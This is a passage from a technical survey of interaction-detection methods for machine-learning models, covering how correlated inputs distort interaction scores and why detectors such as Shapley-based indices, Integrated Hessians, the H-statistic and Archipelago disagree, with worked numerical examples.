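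*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses local differences to find which inputs interact and the form of the interaction. It divides one input's range into intervals and calculates the local difference for each data point. For $f = x_1^3 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$. Within a narrow interval of $x_1$, nearly all the variation in this slope comes from $x_2$, and that variation reveals the interaction. SAILS therefore fits a separate smooth curve for each of the other inputs in every interval. A curve that differs clearly from zero indicates an interaction, and its shape shows how the slope changes with the other input.

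Because the curves are added together, they can represent only pairwise interactions. Heiß and colleagues suggest checking how well they fit, since a poor fit may indicate higher-order interactions. The method's p-values are only a heuristic, because the local differences come directly from the model and lack the random noise that the statistical test assumes.

Heiß and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a real task, and report that it works for pairwise interactions but has limitations when inputs are strongly correlated. This is partly because each curve is centered to average zero within its interval. With correlated inputs, the amount subtracted changes from one interval to the next, which can make a simple interaction look more complicated. Also, if $x_2$ is always close to $x_1$, it hardly varies within a narrow interval of $x_1$, so even a strong interaction produces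 only small differences in slope.

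## How do correlated inputs make main effects look like interactions?

Correlated inputs can distort a measured interaction even when every masked input is realistic. A network that only adds its inputs together can get a large interaction score, because some measures count information the inputs share as an interaction. A network may also have learned an interaction that is absent from the process behind the data, because the interaction was hard to tell apart from a main effect in the training data. An accurate measurement of the network is then misleading about that process.

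### A sum that appears to interact

Take a linear function $f = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ of two Gaussian inputs with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{12}$. Someone who knows $x_1$ expects $x_2$ to be $\mu_2 + (\sigma_{12}/\sigma_1^2)(x_1 - \mu_1)$. The masked model under the conditional reference is therefore

$$F_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2\Big[\mu_2 + \frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}(x_1 - \mu_1)\Big],$$

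and $F_2$ has the same form with the indices swapped. Subtracting $F_0 = \beta_1\mu_1 + \beta_2\mu_2$ gives the main effect of $x_1$:

$$F_1 - F_0 = \Big(\beta_1 + \beta_2\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}\Big)(x_1 - \mu_1).$$

It contains the direct effect of $x_1$ plus whatever $x_1$ predicts about the contribution of $x_2$. The four-term difference is

$$F_{12} - F_1 - F_2 + F_0 = -\beta_2\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}(x_1 - \mu_1) - \beta_1\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}(x_2 - \mu_2).$$

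Fumagalli and colleagues list this result next to those for the baseline and marginal references, which both give a linear function zero interaction.

For example, let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs have means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of $r = 0.5$. At $(1,1)$, each main effect is 1.5, with 1 coming from the input itself and 0.5 from what it predicts about the other input. The main effects sum to 3 but the output is only 2, so the interaction is $-1$, which cancels the amount the main effects counted twice.

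In general, the interaction term here is $-r(x_1 + x_2)$, the sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$, so it does not measure non-additivity. Its sign also depends on the input. With $r = 0.5$, the main effects at $(-1,-1)$ are $-1.5$ each and the interaction is $+1$, although the cause is the same double counting. With $r = -0.5$, the main effects at $(1,1)$ are $0.5$ each and the interaction is $+1$, so two inputs that the function only adds together look complementary.

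Scores based on explained variance have the same problem. Let $v(S)$ be the variance of the conditional masked model $F_S$ over the data, which measures how much of the output's variance the inputs in $S$ can predict. For $x_1 + x_2$, each input alone predicts $(1+r)$ times its own value, so $v(1) = v(2) = (1+r)^2$. Together they predict everything, so $v(12) = 2 + 2r$. The interaction is

$$2(1+r) - 2(1+r)^2 = -2r(1+r),$$

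which is $3 - 2.25 - 2.25 = -1.5$ for $r = 0.5$. In the classical functional ANOVA, this difference would be the interaction's share of the variance, which cannot be negative. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with dependent inputs it also includes the covariances between different terms (Theorem 3). In this example, the variance of the interaction term is 0.75 and the covariances contribute $-2.25$.

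*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives two examples in which correlation produces a nonzero score, one negative and one positive, although the inputs don't interact. In the first, a student gets 4 exam points for doing the homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do the homework, half study that long, and 75% do both or neither. Each input alone explains a variance of 9 and the two together explain 12, so the score is $12 - 9 - 9 = -6$. In the second, homework earns 4 points and attending a review session earns 2. Half the students again do each, but those who did the homework tend to skip the session, and only 25% do both or neither. The average is 3 points whether or not a student attended, so attendance alone explains nothing. Homework alone explains 2.25 and both together explain 3, so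 the score is $3 - 2.25 - 0 = +0.75$.

### What a negative score can mean

Negative scores can arise without shared information. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compares two functions of independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one input is above 0.5, and AND outputs 1 only if both are.

| Function and input | $F_{12}$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_0$ | Interaction |
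|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | $-0.25$ |
| AND, $x_1$ high and $x_2$ low | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | $-0.25$ |

In the OR case, either input is enough, so they are substitutes. In the AND case, the low value of $x_2$ switches off the effect of $x_1$, which Oh calls gating. The interactions are equal, but the main effect of $x_2$ raises the output by 0.25 in the OR case and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND case.

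Oh's method uses this difference. For each feature, it compares three averages: the feature's effect when all the others are absent, its effect when they are all present, and the effect of the others without it. If the other features weaken a feature's effect, the method labels that feature redundant when the others reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and gated when they don't.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on known functions. Labels based only on a feature's main effect and its interaction value never separated redundant from gated features. The full method identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. Adding the sign of the partner's main effect to the interaction values was about 99% correct on redundancy, but this requires knowing which feature is the partner.

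Redundancy in this sense is a property of the model, and correlated data do not guarantee it. When $x_2$ was a near-copy of $x_1$, the models relied mainly on one of the two, and in boosted trees $x_2$ was found to be inactive in 72% of cases. A conditional reference would still give such a pair a negative interaction wherever both inputs raise the output.

### When a network learns a product instead of a curve

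Now suppose the correlation between two standard Gaussian inputs is 0.95, and the true function is $x_1^2$, a curved main effect. Because $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$, the product $x_1x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1^2$. The formulas that König and colleagues use for Gaussian inputs give

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1^2) = 2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x_1x_2) = 1 + r^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_1^2, x_1x_2) = 2r.$$

The squared correlation between $x_1^2$ and the product is then $4r^2/[2(1+r^2)]$, or about 0.95, so the product explains about 95% of the variance of $x_1^2$. If the noise in the outcome has the same variance as the signal, fitting the product instead of $x_1^2$ raises the mean squared error only from 2 to about 2.1.

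It is even easier to confuse a true product with a sum of two curves. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ differ by $(x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, whose variance is 0.005, or about 0.3% of the product's variance. A network trained on a finite, noisy dataset could learn either function, or a mixture of the two, depending on its architecture and initial weights. The table shows the interactions at $(2,2)$.

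| Function | Marginal reference | Conditional reference |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 4.95 | $-2.65$ |
| $x_1^2$ | 0 | $-2.71$ |
| $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ | 0 | $-2.71$ |

As in the earlier binary example, only the marginal reference clearly distinguishes the product from the additive functions. However, retraining the network could change the marginal result from 4.95 to 0 with almost no effect on accuracy.

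Friedman and Popescu warn in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true function. If the true function is additive but curved in one variable, a model can approximate the curve with that variable alone or with interactions involving variables highly correlated with it. They call such interactions spurious and advise against reporting them to anyone who wants to interpret the data. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) repeats the warning for rules such as "if $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is high", which may reflect only the main effects of correlated variables.

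Friedman and Popescu propose a way to discourage such interactions during training, which works only for decision trees. When the algorithm chooses the next variable to split on, it multiplies the estimated improvement by a factor $\kappa > 1$ if that variable already appears higher up on the same path. The tree then tends to fit a curve by splitting repeatedly on one variable rather than switching to a correlated one. They recommend the largest $\kappa$ that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data, since too large a value would also suppress real interactions.

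Another suggestion is to remove correlated features before looking for interactions. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, attribute to Sorokina and colleagues (2008) the finding that correlated features harm detection. Their own detector searches for interactions in an artificial dataset instead of the original data. It creates this dataset by switching features of one input on and off at random and recording the network's outputs. However, they draw the number of absent features uniformly, which leaves some correlation. Two given features are both absent in about a third of the samples, rather than the quarter expected if they were independent, so their on-off indicators have a correlation of about 1/3. This is much weaker than the correlation in the example above.

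### The H-statistic and its null distribution

The pairwise H-statistic, introduced earlier, compares the joint partial dependence of two inputs with the sum of their separate ones. Friedman and Popescu also define a version that tests whether input $j$ interacts with anything at all:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i\left[f(x^{(i)}) - F_j(x_j^{(i)}) - F_{-j}(x_{-j}^{(i)})\right]^2}{\sum_i f(x^{(i)})^2}.$$

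Here $F_{-j}$ is the partial dependence on all inputs except $j$, and every function is shifted to average zero over the data.

Both versions are zero for an additive network, whatever the correlation. If $f = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, averaging over all inputs except $j$ leaves $g_j(x_j)$ plus a constant, and averaging over all except $j$ and $k$ leaves $g_j(x_j) + g_k(x_k)$ plus another constant. Shifting each function to average zero removes the constants, so $F_{jk} = F_j + F_k$ at every data point and the numerator is zero. The same argument gives $f = F_j + F_{-j}$. This holds for correlated inputs because the marginal reference uses the same averaging distribution whatever values the kept inputs take, so the constants depend only on $c$ and the average of each $g_i$.

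The H-statistic therefore avoids double counting, but it is very sensitive to which function the network happened to learn. With a correlation of 0.95, $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ are nearly identical on the data, but $H_{12}^2$ is 1 for the first when both means are zero, as calculated earlier, and 0 for the second.

To judge whether a value of $H$ is evidence of an interaction in the true function, Friedman and Popescu compare it with the values that arise when there is none. Their procedure, a variant of the parametric bootstrap, has four steps:

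1. Fit an additive model $F_A$ to the original data.
2. Make an artificial dataset with the same input rows. The outcome in each row is the prediction of $F_A$ plus the prediction error from another, randomly chosen row.
3. Train the full model on the artificial data in exactly the same way as the original model, and calculate $H$.
4. Repeat with new random errors, and compare the original $H$ with the resulting values.

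The artificial data have the same correlations as the original data but no interactions. Any interaction the model learns from them is spurious, so the comparison accounts for both noise and correlation. The method works for any kind of model, but each repetition requires training a new model.

The test has little power when the inputs are highly correlated. If the true function is $x_1x_2$ and the correlation is 0.95, an additive model can reproduce 99.7% of its variance, so the artificial outcomes closely resemble the real ones. Failing to find an interaction is then only weak evidence that the true function has none.

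Friedman and Popescu tried the test on 5,000 artificial data points with 100 inputs, of which eight mattered and five interacted. With ten bootstrap runs, the five interacting inputs stood out clearly. But Friedman and Popescu generated the input values at random with no built-in correlation, so this experiment does not show how well the test handles correlated inputs.

Separately, dividing by the size of the joint effect can inflate the score of two inputs that have almost no effect, because small errors in the fitted network are divided by a tiny number. This probably explains why the pairwise H-statistic did poorly on some models in Oh's simulations, which used correlated inputs in only one scenario. It ranked the true pairs first for random forests, but true pairs made up only 54% of its top-ranked pairs for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks, while the other scores, averaged over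 inputs, ranked every true pair first. Friedman and Popescu note that the ratio does not reflect an interaction's importance to the whole model, and suggest dividing by the total variance of the predictions instead.

### Real interactions that correlation hides

Correlation can also make a real interaction hard to find. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, simulate an outcome with one interaction:

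$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \mathrm{sign}(x_1x_2) + x_3 + x_4.$$

The interaction term is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and $-1$ otherwise. A good importance measure should therefore rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ and $x_4$. In one version, all four inputs are independent. In the other, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a random component and have a correlation of 0.5, as do $x_3$ and $x_4$.

Janssen and colleagues compare two importance measures. Marginal contribution feature importance (MCI) is the largest gain in predictive power from adding a feature to any set of the others. Their own measure, ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI), first removes the other features' dependence on the feature of interest. When measuring the importance of $x_1$, for example, one can replace $x_2$ with its residual from a linear regression on $x_1$. UMFI is the gain in predictive power from adding $x_1$ to these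 modified features.

One can calculate both measures exactly for a perfect predictor, using explained variance as the measure of predictive power.

| Measure | Inputs | $x_1$ and $x_2$, each | $x_3$ and $x_4$, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | Independent | 2 | 1 |
| MCI | Correlated | 4.55 | 4.50 |
| UMFI | Independent | 2 | 1 |
| UMFI | Correlated | 5.29 | 4.50 |

When inputs are correlated, MCI leaves out almost all of the interaction. The gain from $x_1$ is only 2.34 when $x_2$ is already available, because $x_2$ predicts much of what $x_1$ would add. Without $x_2$, the gain is 4.55, and MCI uses the larger value. But $x_1$ alone predicts hardly anything about the interaction term, because the sign of a product depends on both factors. UMFI keeps the part of $x_2$ that is independent of $x_1$, which is enough, together with $x_1$, to recover $x_2$ and the interaction.

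Janssen and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where they generated 1,000 data points, measured predictive power with random forests, and repeated this 100 times. With independent inputs, both MCI and UMFI ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other two inputs. With correlated inputs, MCI gave all four inputs about the same importance, while UMFI still ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ clearly higher.

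A four-term difference in explained variance does not isolate the interaction either. The difference is $6.89 - 4.55 - 4.55 = -2.21$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $6 - 4.5 - 4.5 = -3$ for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Both pairs look redundant, although only one of them interacts.

UMFI measures the importance of single features, so a high score does not show whether an interaction caused it. The method also relies on successfully removing the dependence between features. Linear regression does this perfectly for Gaussian data, but Janssen and colleagues found that neither of their two removal methods produced independent features on a hydrology dataset with more shared information.

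### Generalized functional ANOVA

The conditional reference gives $x_1 + x_2$ an interaction because it calculates each main effect as if the other input did not have one. Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007) instead determines all the terms together. It looks for terms $f_S$ that add up to $f$ and satisfy a condition called hierarchical orthogonality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_S(X_S)\,g(X_T)\big] = 0$$

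for every smaller subset $T$ of $S$ and every function $g$ of the inputs in $T$. The interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ must therefore average zero and be uncorrelated with every function of $x_1$ alone and every function of $x_2$ alone. If $x_1$ alone can predict part of it, that part belongs in a main effect. The term $-r(x_1 + x_2)$ from the conditional reference fails this condition, because its average given $x_1$ is $-r(1+r)x_1$.

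With two inputs, the interaction is the remainder after subtracting from $f$ the additive function $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$ that has the smallest mean squared difference from $f$ over the data. König and colleagues prove that this is the only additive function whose remainder meets the condition (Theorem 5). If $f$ is additive, the closest additive function is $f$ itself, so the remainder is zero whatever the correlation.

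For the product of two standard Gaussian inputs, their calculation gives the interaction

$$h = x_1x_2 - \frac{r}{1+r^2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \frac{r(1-r^2)}{1+r^2}.$$

The squared terms that $h$ subtracts become curved main effects. As the correlation $r$ rises, these main effects account for more of the product's variance, and the interaction's share falls as $\left[(1-r^2)/(1+r^2)\right]^2$.

| Correlation | Share of the variance of $x_1x_2$ left in the interaction |
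|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% |

At $(2,2)$ with a correlation of 0.95, the interaction is 0.05 for $x_1x_2$ and 0 for both $x_1^2$ and $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$. The method thus gives similar results for functions that are similar on the data and assigns no interaction to additive functions. Neither the marginal nor the conditional reference has both properties.

A drawback of the generalized functional ANOVA is that a network that multiplies correlated inputs can appear almost additive, because the method assigns to main effects everything they can represent on the data and counts only the remainder as an interaction. Someone who wants to know how the network would respond if $x_1$ and $x_2$ diverged still needs a baseline or a marginal reference.

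Until recently, the decomposition was also hard to calculate, because there was no general formula for correlated inputs. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) provides one for categorical inputs. For two binary inputs, the formula gives an interaction of the form $c\,s(x)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the input, $s(x)$ is $+1$ if the two values are equal and $-1$ if they differ, and $c$ is a constant.

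Dividing by the probability is what makes the term satisfy Hooker's condition. To average it given $x_1$, one weights each value by its probability, which cancels $p(x)$ and leaves $+c$ and $-c$, whose sum is zero. To find $c$, take the four-term difference of $f$ over the four possible inputs, which removes the main effects. For the earlier ReLU unit on binary inputs with correlation $r$, this difference is 1, and

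$$1 = c\left[\frac{2}{(1+r)/4} + \frac{2}{(1-r)/4}\right] = \frac{16c}{1-r^2}.$$

So $c = (1-r^2)/16$, and the interaction at $(1,1)$ is $(1-r)/4$. This interaction and the conditional value, $(1-3r)/4$, both decrease as the correlation rises, but only the conditional value can become negative.

With more inputs or categories, the same idea requires solving a system of linear equations. Ferrere and colleagues report that standard computers can do this for up to about 10,000 possible combinations of values. The decomposition is unique only if every combination has a positive probability. If some never occur, as when two inputs are always equal, several decompositions fit the data, and the interaction depends on which one the analyst chooses. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest, which favours low-order terms.

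For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds each term from products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family on the interval from $-1$ to 1, and divides these products by the joint density of the term's inputs. The density cancels just as the probability did, and the condition holds because each polynomial integrates to zero. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one decomposition of this form, and that this decomposition is stable. Its coefficients can be estimated from data, for instance by least squares.

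The proof assumes that every input has a bounded range and that the joint density stays between two positive constants. Gaussian inputs violate this assumption, as do inputs that satisfy an exact equation. Strongly correlated inputs may meet it in theory, but their joint density is close to zero over much of the range, and dividing by a small estimated density can greatly amplify errors. Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a proof of concept and leave its convergence to later work. In their experiments, main effects and pairwise interactions often accounted for most of the variance in a model's output.

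### Splitting importance into three parts

König and colleagues use the same definition of an interaction to explain scores based on predictive power. Their method, DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies), divides the inputs into two groups, $J$ and $K$. Let $g_J + g_K$ be the best predictor that allows interactions within each group but not between them, and let $h$ be what the best unrestricted predictor adds to it. They prove that

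$$v(J \cup K) - v(J) - v(K) = \mathrm{Var}(h) - D,$$

where

$$D = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_J \mid X_K]\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_K \mid X_J]\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_J, g_K).$$

The predictive power of both groups together is therefore $v(J) + v(K) + \mathrm{Var}(h) - D$, where $v(J)$ and $v(K)$ are their standalone contributions, $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the interaction part and $-D$ is the dependence part. The two variances in $D$ measure how well each group can predict the other's main effect, so they always lower the total. The covariance can have either sign, and it is negative when inputs that tend to occur together push the outcome in opposite directions, as with homework and the review session.

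For $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, $h$ is zero, the two variances add up to $2r^2 = 0.5$, and the covariance term is $2r = 1$, so the score of $-1.5$ comes entirely from dependence. The table gives the parts for this sum and four of König and colleagues' examples. The OR exam has the same students as the homework and studying example, but they score 7 if they did either and $-1$ if they did neither. The last row uses the same two Gaussian inputs as the first.

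| Outcome | Interaction part | Dependence part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | $-1.5$ | $-1.5$ |
| Homework and studying | 0 | $-6$ | $-6$ |
| Homework and review session | 0 | $+0.75$ | $+0.75$ |
| OR exam | 3 | $-6$ | $-3$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt{6}\,x_1x_2$ | 2.7 | $-2.7$ | 0 |

In the last row, the effects of interaction and dependence cancel exactly. The total and the share of variance that each input explains on its own are the same as for two independent inputs that the function merely adds. A score calculated only from these predictive powers therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

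König and colleagues applied DIP to leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, the loss of predictive power when one feature is removed. They used explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model that can include selected interactions. In wine-quality data, residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores, but sugar's standalone contribution accounted for little of it. Sugar makes wine denser, and the two properties have opposite effects on quality, so each masks the other's effect unless the model includes both. Citric acidity had almost no LOCO importance despite being one of the best single predictors, because other features, mainly volatile acidity, carried the same information.

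In California house price data, most of the importance of latitude and longitude came from interactions. Income and proximity to the ocean were useful on their own, but their LOCO scores were low because other features could replace them.

DIP needs only three extra models for each pair of groups, regardless of the groups' size. It assumes that accuracy is measured by squared error. The main effects are unique only if the inputs satisfy conditions similar to those of Ferrere and colleagues, such as a positive probability for every combination of discrete values. DIP describes how the data predict the outcome rather than how a particular network works, but the formula also holds if the network's output replaces the outcome.

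In practice, König and colleagues estimate $h$ as the difference between two fitted models, so the estimate depends on how well the additive model fits. If that model is not flexible enough to fit a curved main effect, the missing curvature ends up in $h$, and the main effect again looks like an interaction.

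## Why do interaction detectors disagree on the same network?

Two interaction detectors can disagree even when they use the same network, input and reference. A pair of features often belongs to larger interactions, and detectors differ in how much of those larger interactions they assign to the pair. They also use different information. Some compare outputs with each feature present or absent, some take derivatives along a path, and some use the network's weights.

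### Five scores for one pair

For the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, the four-term difference for inputs 1 and 2 is $3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$ if input 3 is absent and $5 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 2$ if it is present. The other inputs that are present form the pair's context, and four standard scores are weighted averages of this difference over contexts.

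| Score | Weight without input 3 | Weight with input 3 | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, order 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Full interaction | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two indices in the middle extend the Shapley value to pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight. The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, gives smaller contexts more total weight. With $n$ inputs, contexts of size $t$ have a total weight of $2(n-1-t)/[n(n-1)]$.

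The scores also follow from how each method divides the pure interactions. The pair and the triple each have a pure interaction of 1. Each of the four methods scores the pair as its own pure interaction plus none, a third, half or all of the triple's. Shapley-Taylor divides the triple's interaction equally among its three pairs, so its scores for single inputs and pairs add up to the output, 5. The Shapley interaction index gives half of the triple's interaction to each of the three pairs, which distributes 1.5 in total when the triple has only 1. Its pair scores add up to 2.5, although the Shapley values of the single inputs already add up to the whole output.

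Integrated Hessians, the derivative-based method mentioned earlier, gives the pair $13/18$, or about 0.72, which lies outside the range from 1 to 2. For a product of powers with exponents $m_1, m_2, \dots$, its score for inputs $i$ and $j$ is a fraction $2m_im_j/(\sum_k m_k)^2$ of the product's value. The pair gets half of $x_1x_2$ and two ninths of $x_1x_2x_3$, and $1/2 + 2/9 = 13/18$. Main effects and other pairs get the rest. The score is the sum of two equal entries in the method's table, one for $(1,2)$ and one for $(2,1)$. Software that prints only one entry shows $13/36$, so two analysts can report scores that differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

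The gap between methods grows with the order of the interaction. If the function is a product of ten inputs that all equal 1, each pair has a full interaction of 1, a Shapley interaction index of $1/9$, a Shapley-Taylor index of $1/45$ and an Integrated Hessians score of $1/50$.

Rankings can change too. For $x_1x_2 + c\,x_3x_4x_5$ at an input of ones, the full interaction ranks the pair $(3,4)$ above $(1,2)$ when $c > 1$, the Shapley interaction index when $c > 2$, Integrated Hessians when $c > 2.25$, and Shapley-Taylor only when $c > 3$. The pure interaction never ranks $(3,4)$ above $(1,2)$. At $c = 2.5$, the two Shapley-based indices rank different pairs first, although both use the same masked outputs.

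### Methods as rules for sharing out synergies

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this way of comparing methods is general. They call a pure interaction, treated as a function of the input, a synergy function, or synergy. A linear method's result for a sum of functions is the sum of its results for each function. Since every function is a sum of synergies, a linear method is fully determined by its results for individual synergies. The Shapley-Taylor index, for example, is the only linear method that assigns each synergy of one or two inputs to its own set of inputs and divides each larger synergy equally among its pairs of inputs.

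Methods based on derivatives need a finer rule because they treat different synergies of the same inputs differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if such a method is linear, and its results for a function's Taylor approximations converge to its result for the function, then its results for products of powers of the inputs determine the method. The theorem covers functions that equal their Taylor series, so it excludes ReLU networks unless they are first smoothed.

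Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the difference with $x_1^{100}x_2$. The Shapley value splits the output equally between the two inputs, while Integrated Gradients, the single-feature method from which Integrated Hessians derives, gives $100/101$ of it to $x_1$. They find the second split more equitable because $x_1$ has the much larger exponent.

Because of the same property, Integrated Hessians assigns only 2% of the output to the pair by the formula above. It counts the other 98% as a main effect of $x_1$, even though bringing in $x_1$ alone with a baseline of zeros leaves the output at zero. The methods in the table above that use only masked outputs would all assign 100% to the pair.

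Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat this as a defect. They propose that a method for pairs should never assign part of a two-input synergy to a single input, and they modify Integrated Hessians accordingly. The modified version assigns each synergy of one or two inputs entirely to that input or pair, and applies the original rule only to synergies of three or more inputs. In the three-input example, this raises the pair's score from $13/18$ to $1 + 2/9 = 11/9$.

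They doubt that any single method is best, because different sets of reasonable requirements lead to different methods. For instance, Shapley-Taylor may suit a search for strong interactions of a chosen size, since it assigns all larger synergies to interactions of that size.

### Derivatives along a path

The simplest derivative-based detector takes the mixed second derivative at the input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) shows that this can fail even for a smooth network. The network in its example computes exclusive-or (XOR), so its output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. The output is nearly flat around each of the four possible inputs, and all second derivatives there are close to zero. Integrated Hessians instead integrates second derivatives along the path from the baseline to the input, and finds the strong negative interaction when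 both features are on.

For a ReLU network, the path alone does not help because the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which rounds off the kink and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ increases. This requires no retraining. For a network with one softplus unit, they prove a bound on the number of points needed along the path, which grows with $\beta^2$. A high $\beta$ thus keeps the smoothed network close to the original but makes the calculation more expensive, while a low $\beta$ is cheaper but explains a slightly different network.

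Even with very little smoothing, Integrated Hessians gives a different result from the four-term difference. For the earlier unit $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, the four-term difference is 1. As $\beta$ increases, the interaction measured by Integrated Hessians approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, about 0.35, and the remaining 0.65 is assigned to the main effects.

A path can also miss a kink entirely. With the same input and baseline, the unit $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ outputs 0.5 when only input 1 is present and 0 otherwise, so the four-term difference is $-0.5$. The two inputs are equal everywhere on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the unit never switches on. With $\beta = 10$, Integrated Hessians gives about $-0.03$, which comes only from the smoothing.

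Masked outputs have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure the network's behavior at inputs between the baseline and the explained values. The function $x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$ is zero at all four corners of the same square, so every score computed from those corners is zero. Integrated Hessians gives $2/4 - 4/9 = 1/18$, which correctly shows that the inputs interact somewhere along the path.

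### Testing a pair in two contexts

Averaging over all contexts is expensive, since a pair in a network with 40 inputs has $2^{38}$, or about 275 billion. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduce Archipelago, whose detector uses only two. In one, the other inputs keep the values from the input being explained. In the other, they all take their baseline values. The detector calculates the four-term difference in each context, divides it by the two inputs' distances from the baseline, squares it, and averages the two squares:

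$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(\text{others present})}{h_ih_j}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(\text{others absent})}{h_ih_j}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the four-term difference and $h_i = |x_i - b_i|$. In the three-input example, the differences are 2 and 1 and both distances are 1, so the score is $(4 + 1)/2 = 2.5$. The score combines the full and the pure interaction, but squaring removes the sign that distinguishes complements from substitutes.

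Dividing by the distances can remove the score's dependence on the baseline. For the product $w(x_p - d_p)(x_q - d_q)$ from earlier, the four-term difference is $w(x_p - b_p)(x_q - b_q)$, and the division leaves $w$ or $-w$. The score is therefore $w^2$ for any baseline that differs from the input in both coordinates. It measures the interaction's strength per unit of change rather than its contribution to this prediction. For text and images, Tsang and colleagues set the distances to 1, so those scores still depend on the baseline.

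The detector can miss a pair that interacts only when one other input is present and another is absent. For $x_1x_2x_3(1 - x_4)$ at an input of ones with a baseline of zeros, the four-term difference for inputs 1 and 2 is zero in both contexts the detector tests, but their Shapley interaction index is $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. Tsang and colleagues assume such cases do not occur, reasoning that a blank word should not combine with real words to create a special meaning. They also merge overlapping pairs into larger groups, so inputs 1 and 2 would still end up in one group here, because each interacts with input 4 when the other inputs are present.

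To test the assumption, they added more contexts for a language model and an image network, and the top-ranked pairs soon stopped changing. This supports the shortcut, but the added contexts were random and usually had about half of the inputs present. Deng and colleagues found the weakest interactions in such contexts, so adding more of them may have been unlikely to change a ranking of squared scores much.

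### When two scores measure different things

Some disagreements arise because one method measures an interaction and another measures the total effect of a group of features. Janizek and colleagues studied DistilBERT, a small language model, on reviews such as "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each adjective makes the review more negative, but pairs of adjectives have positive interactions because each additional adjective does less than it would alone. The model was already 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and three more adjectives raised this only to 99.84%.

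Tsang and colleagues consider a positive interaction score for "bad" and "awful" hard to interpret. Their alternative, ArchAttribute, measures the joint effect $F_{12} - F_0$, where $F_{12}$ is the model's output with both words and $F_0$ is its output with neither. Suppose a sentiment score is 0 with neither word, $-0.8$ with either one alone and $-0.95$ with both. The joint effect is then $-0.95$, while the interaction is $-0.95 + 0.8 + 0.8 = +0.65$. Both values are correct, and the positive interaction means that the words are partly redundant.

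In a test on the language model BERT, Tsang and colleagues compared the most extreme scores for phrases with people's ratings of those phrases. The correlation was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. But the raters judged how positive or negative a whole phrase was, which is much closer to a joint effect than to a departure from additivity. Janizek and colleagues also object that ArchAttribute gives the value of a group rather than an interaction, and they compare their method only with Archipelago's detector. The correlations show which score best matches the sentiment of a phrase, but they are weak evidence of which detector finds interactions more reliably.

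### Detectors that read the weights

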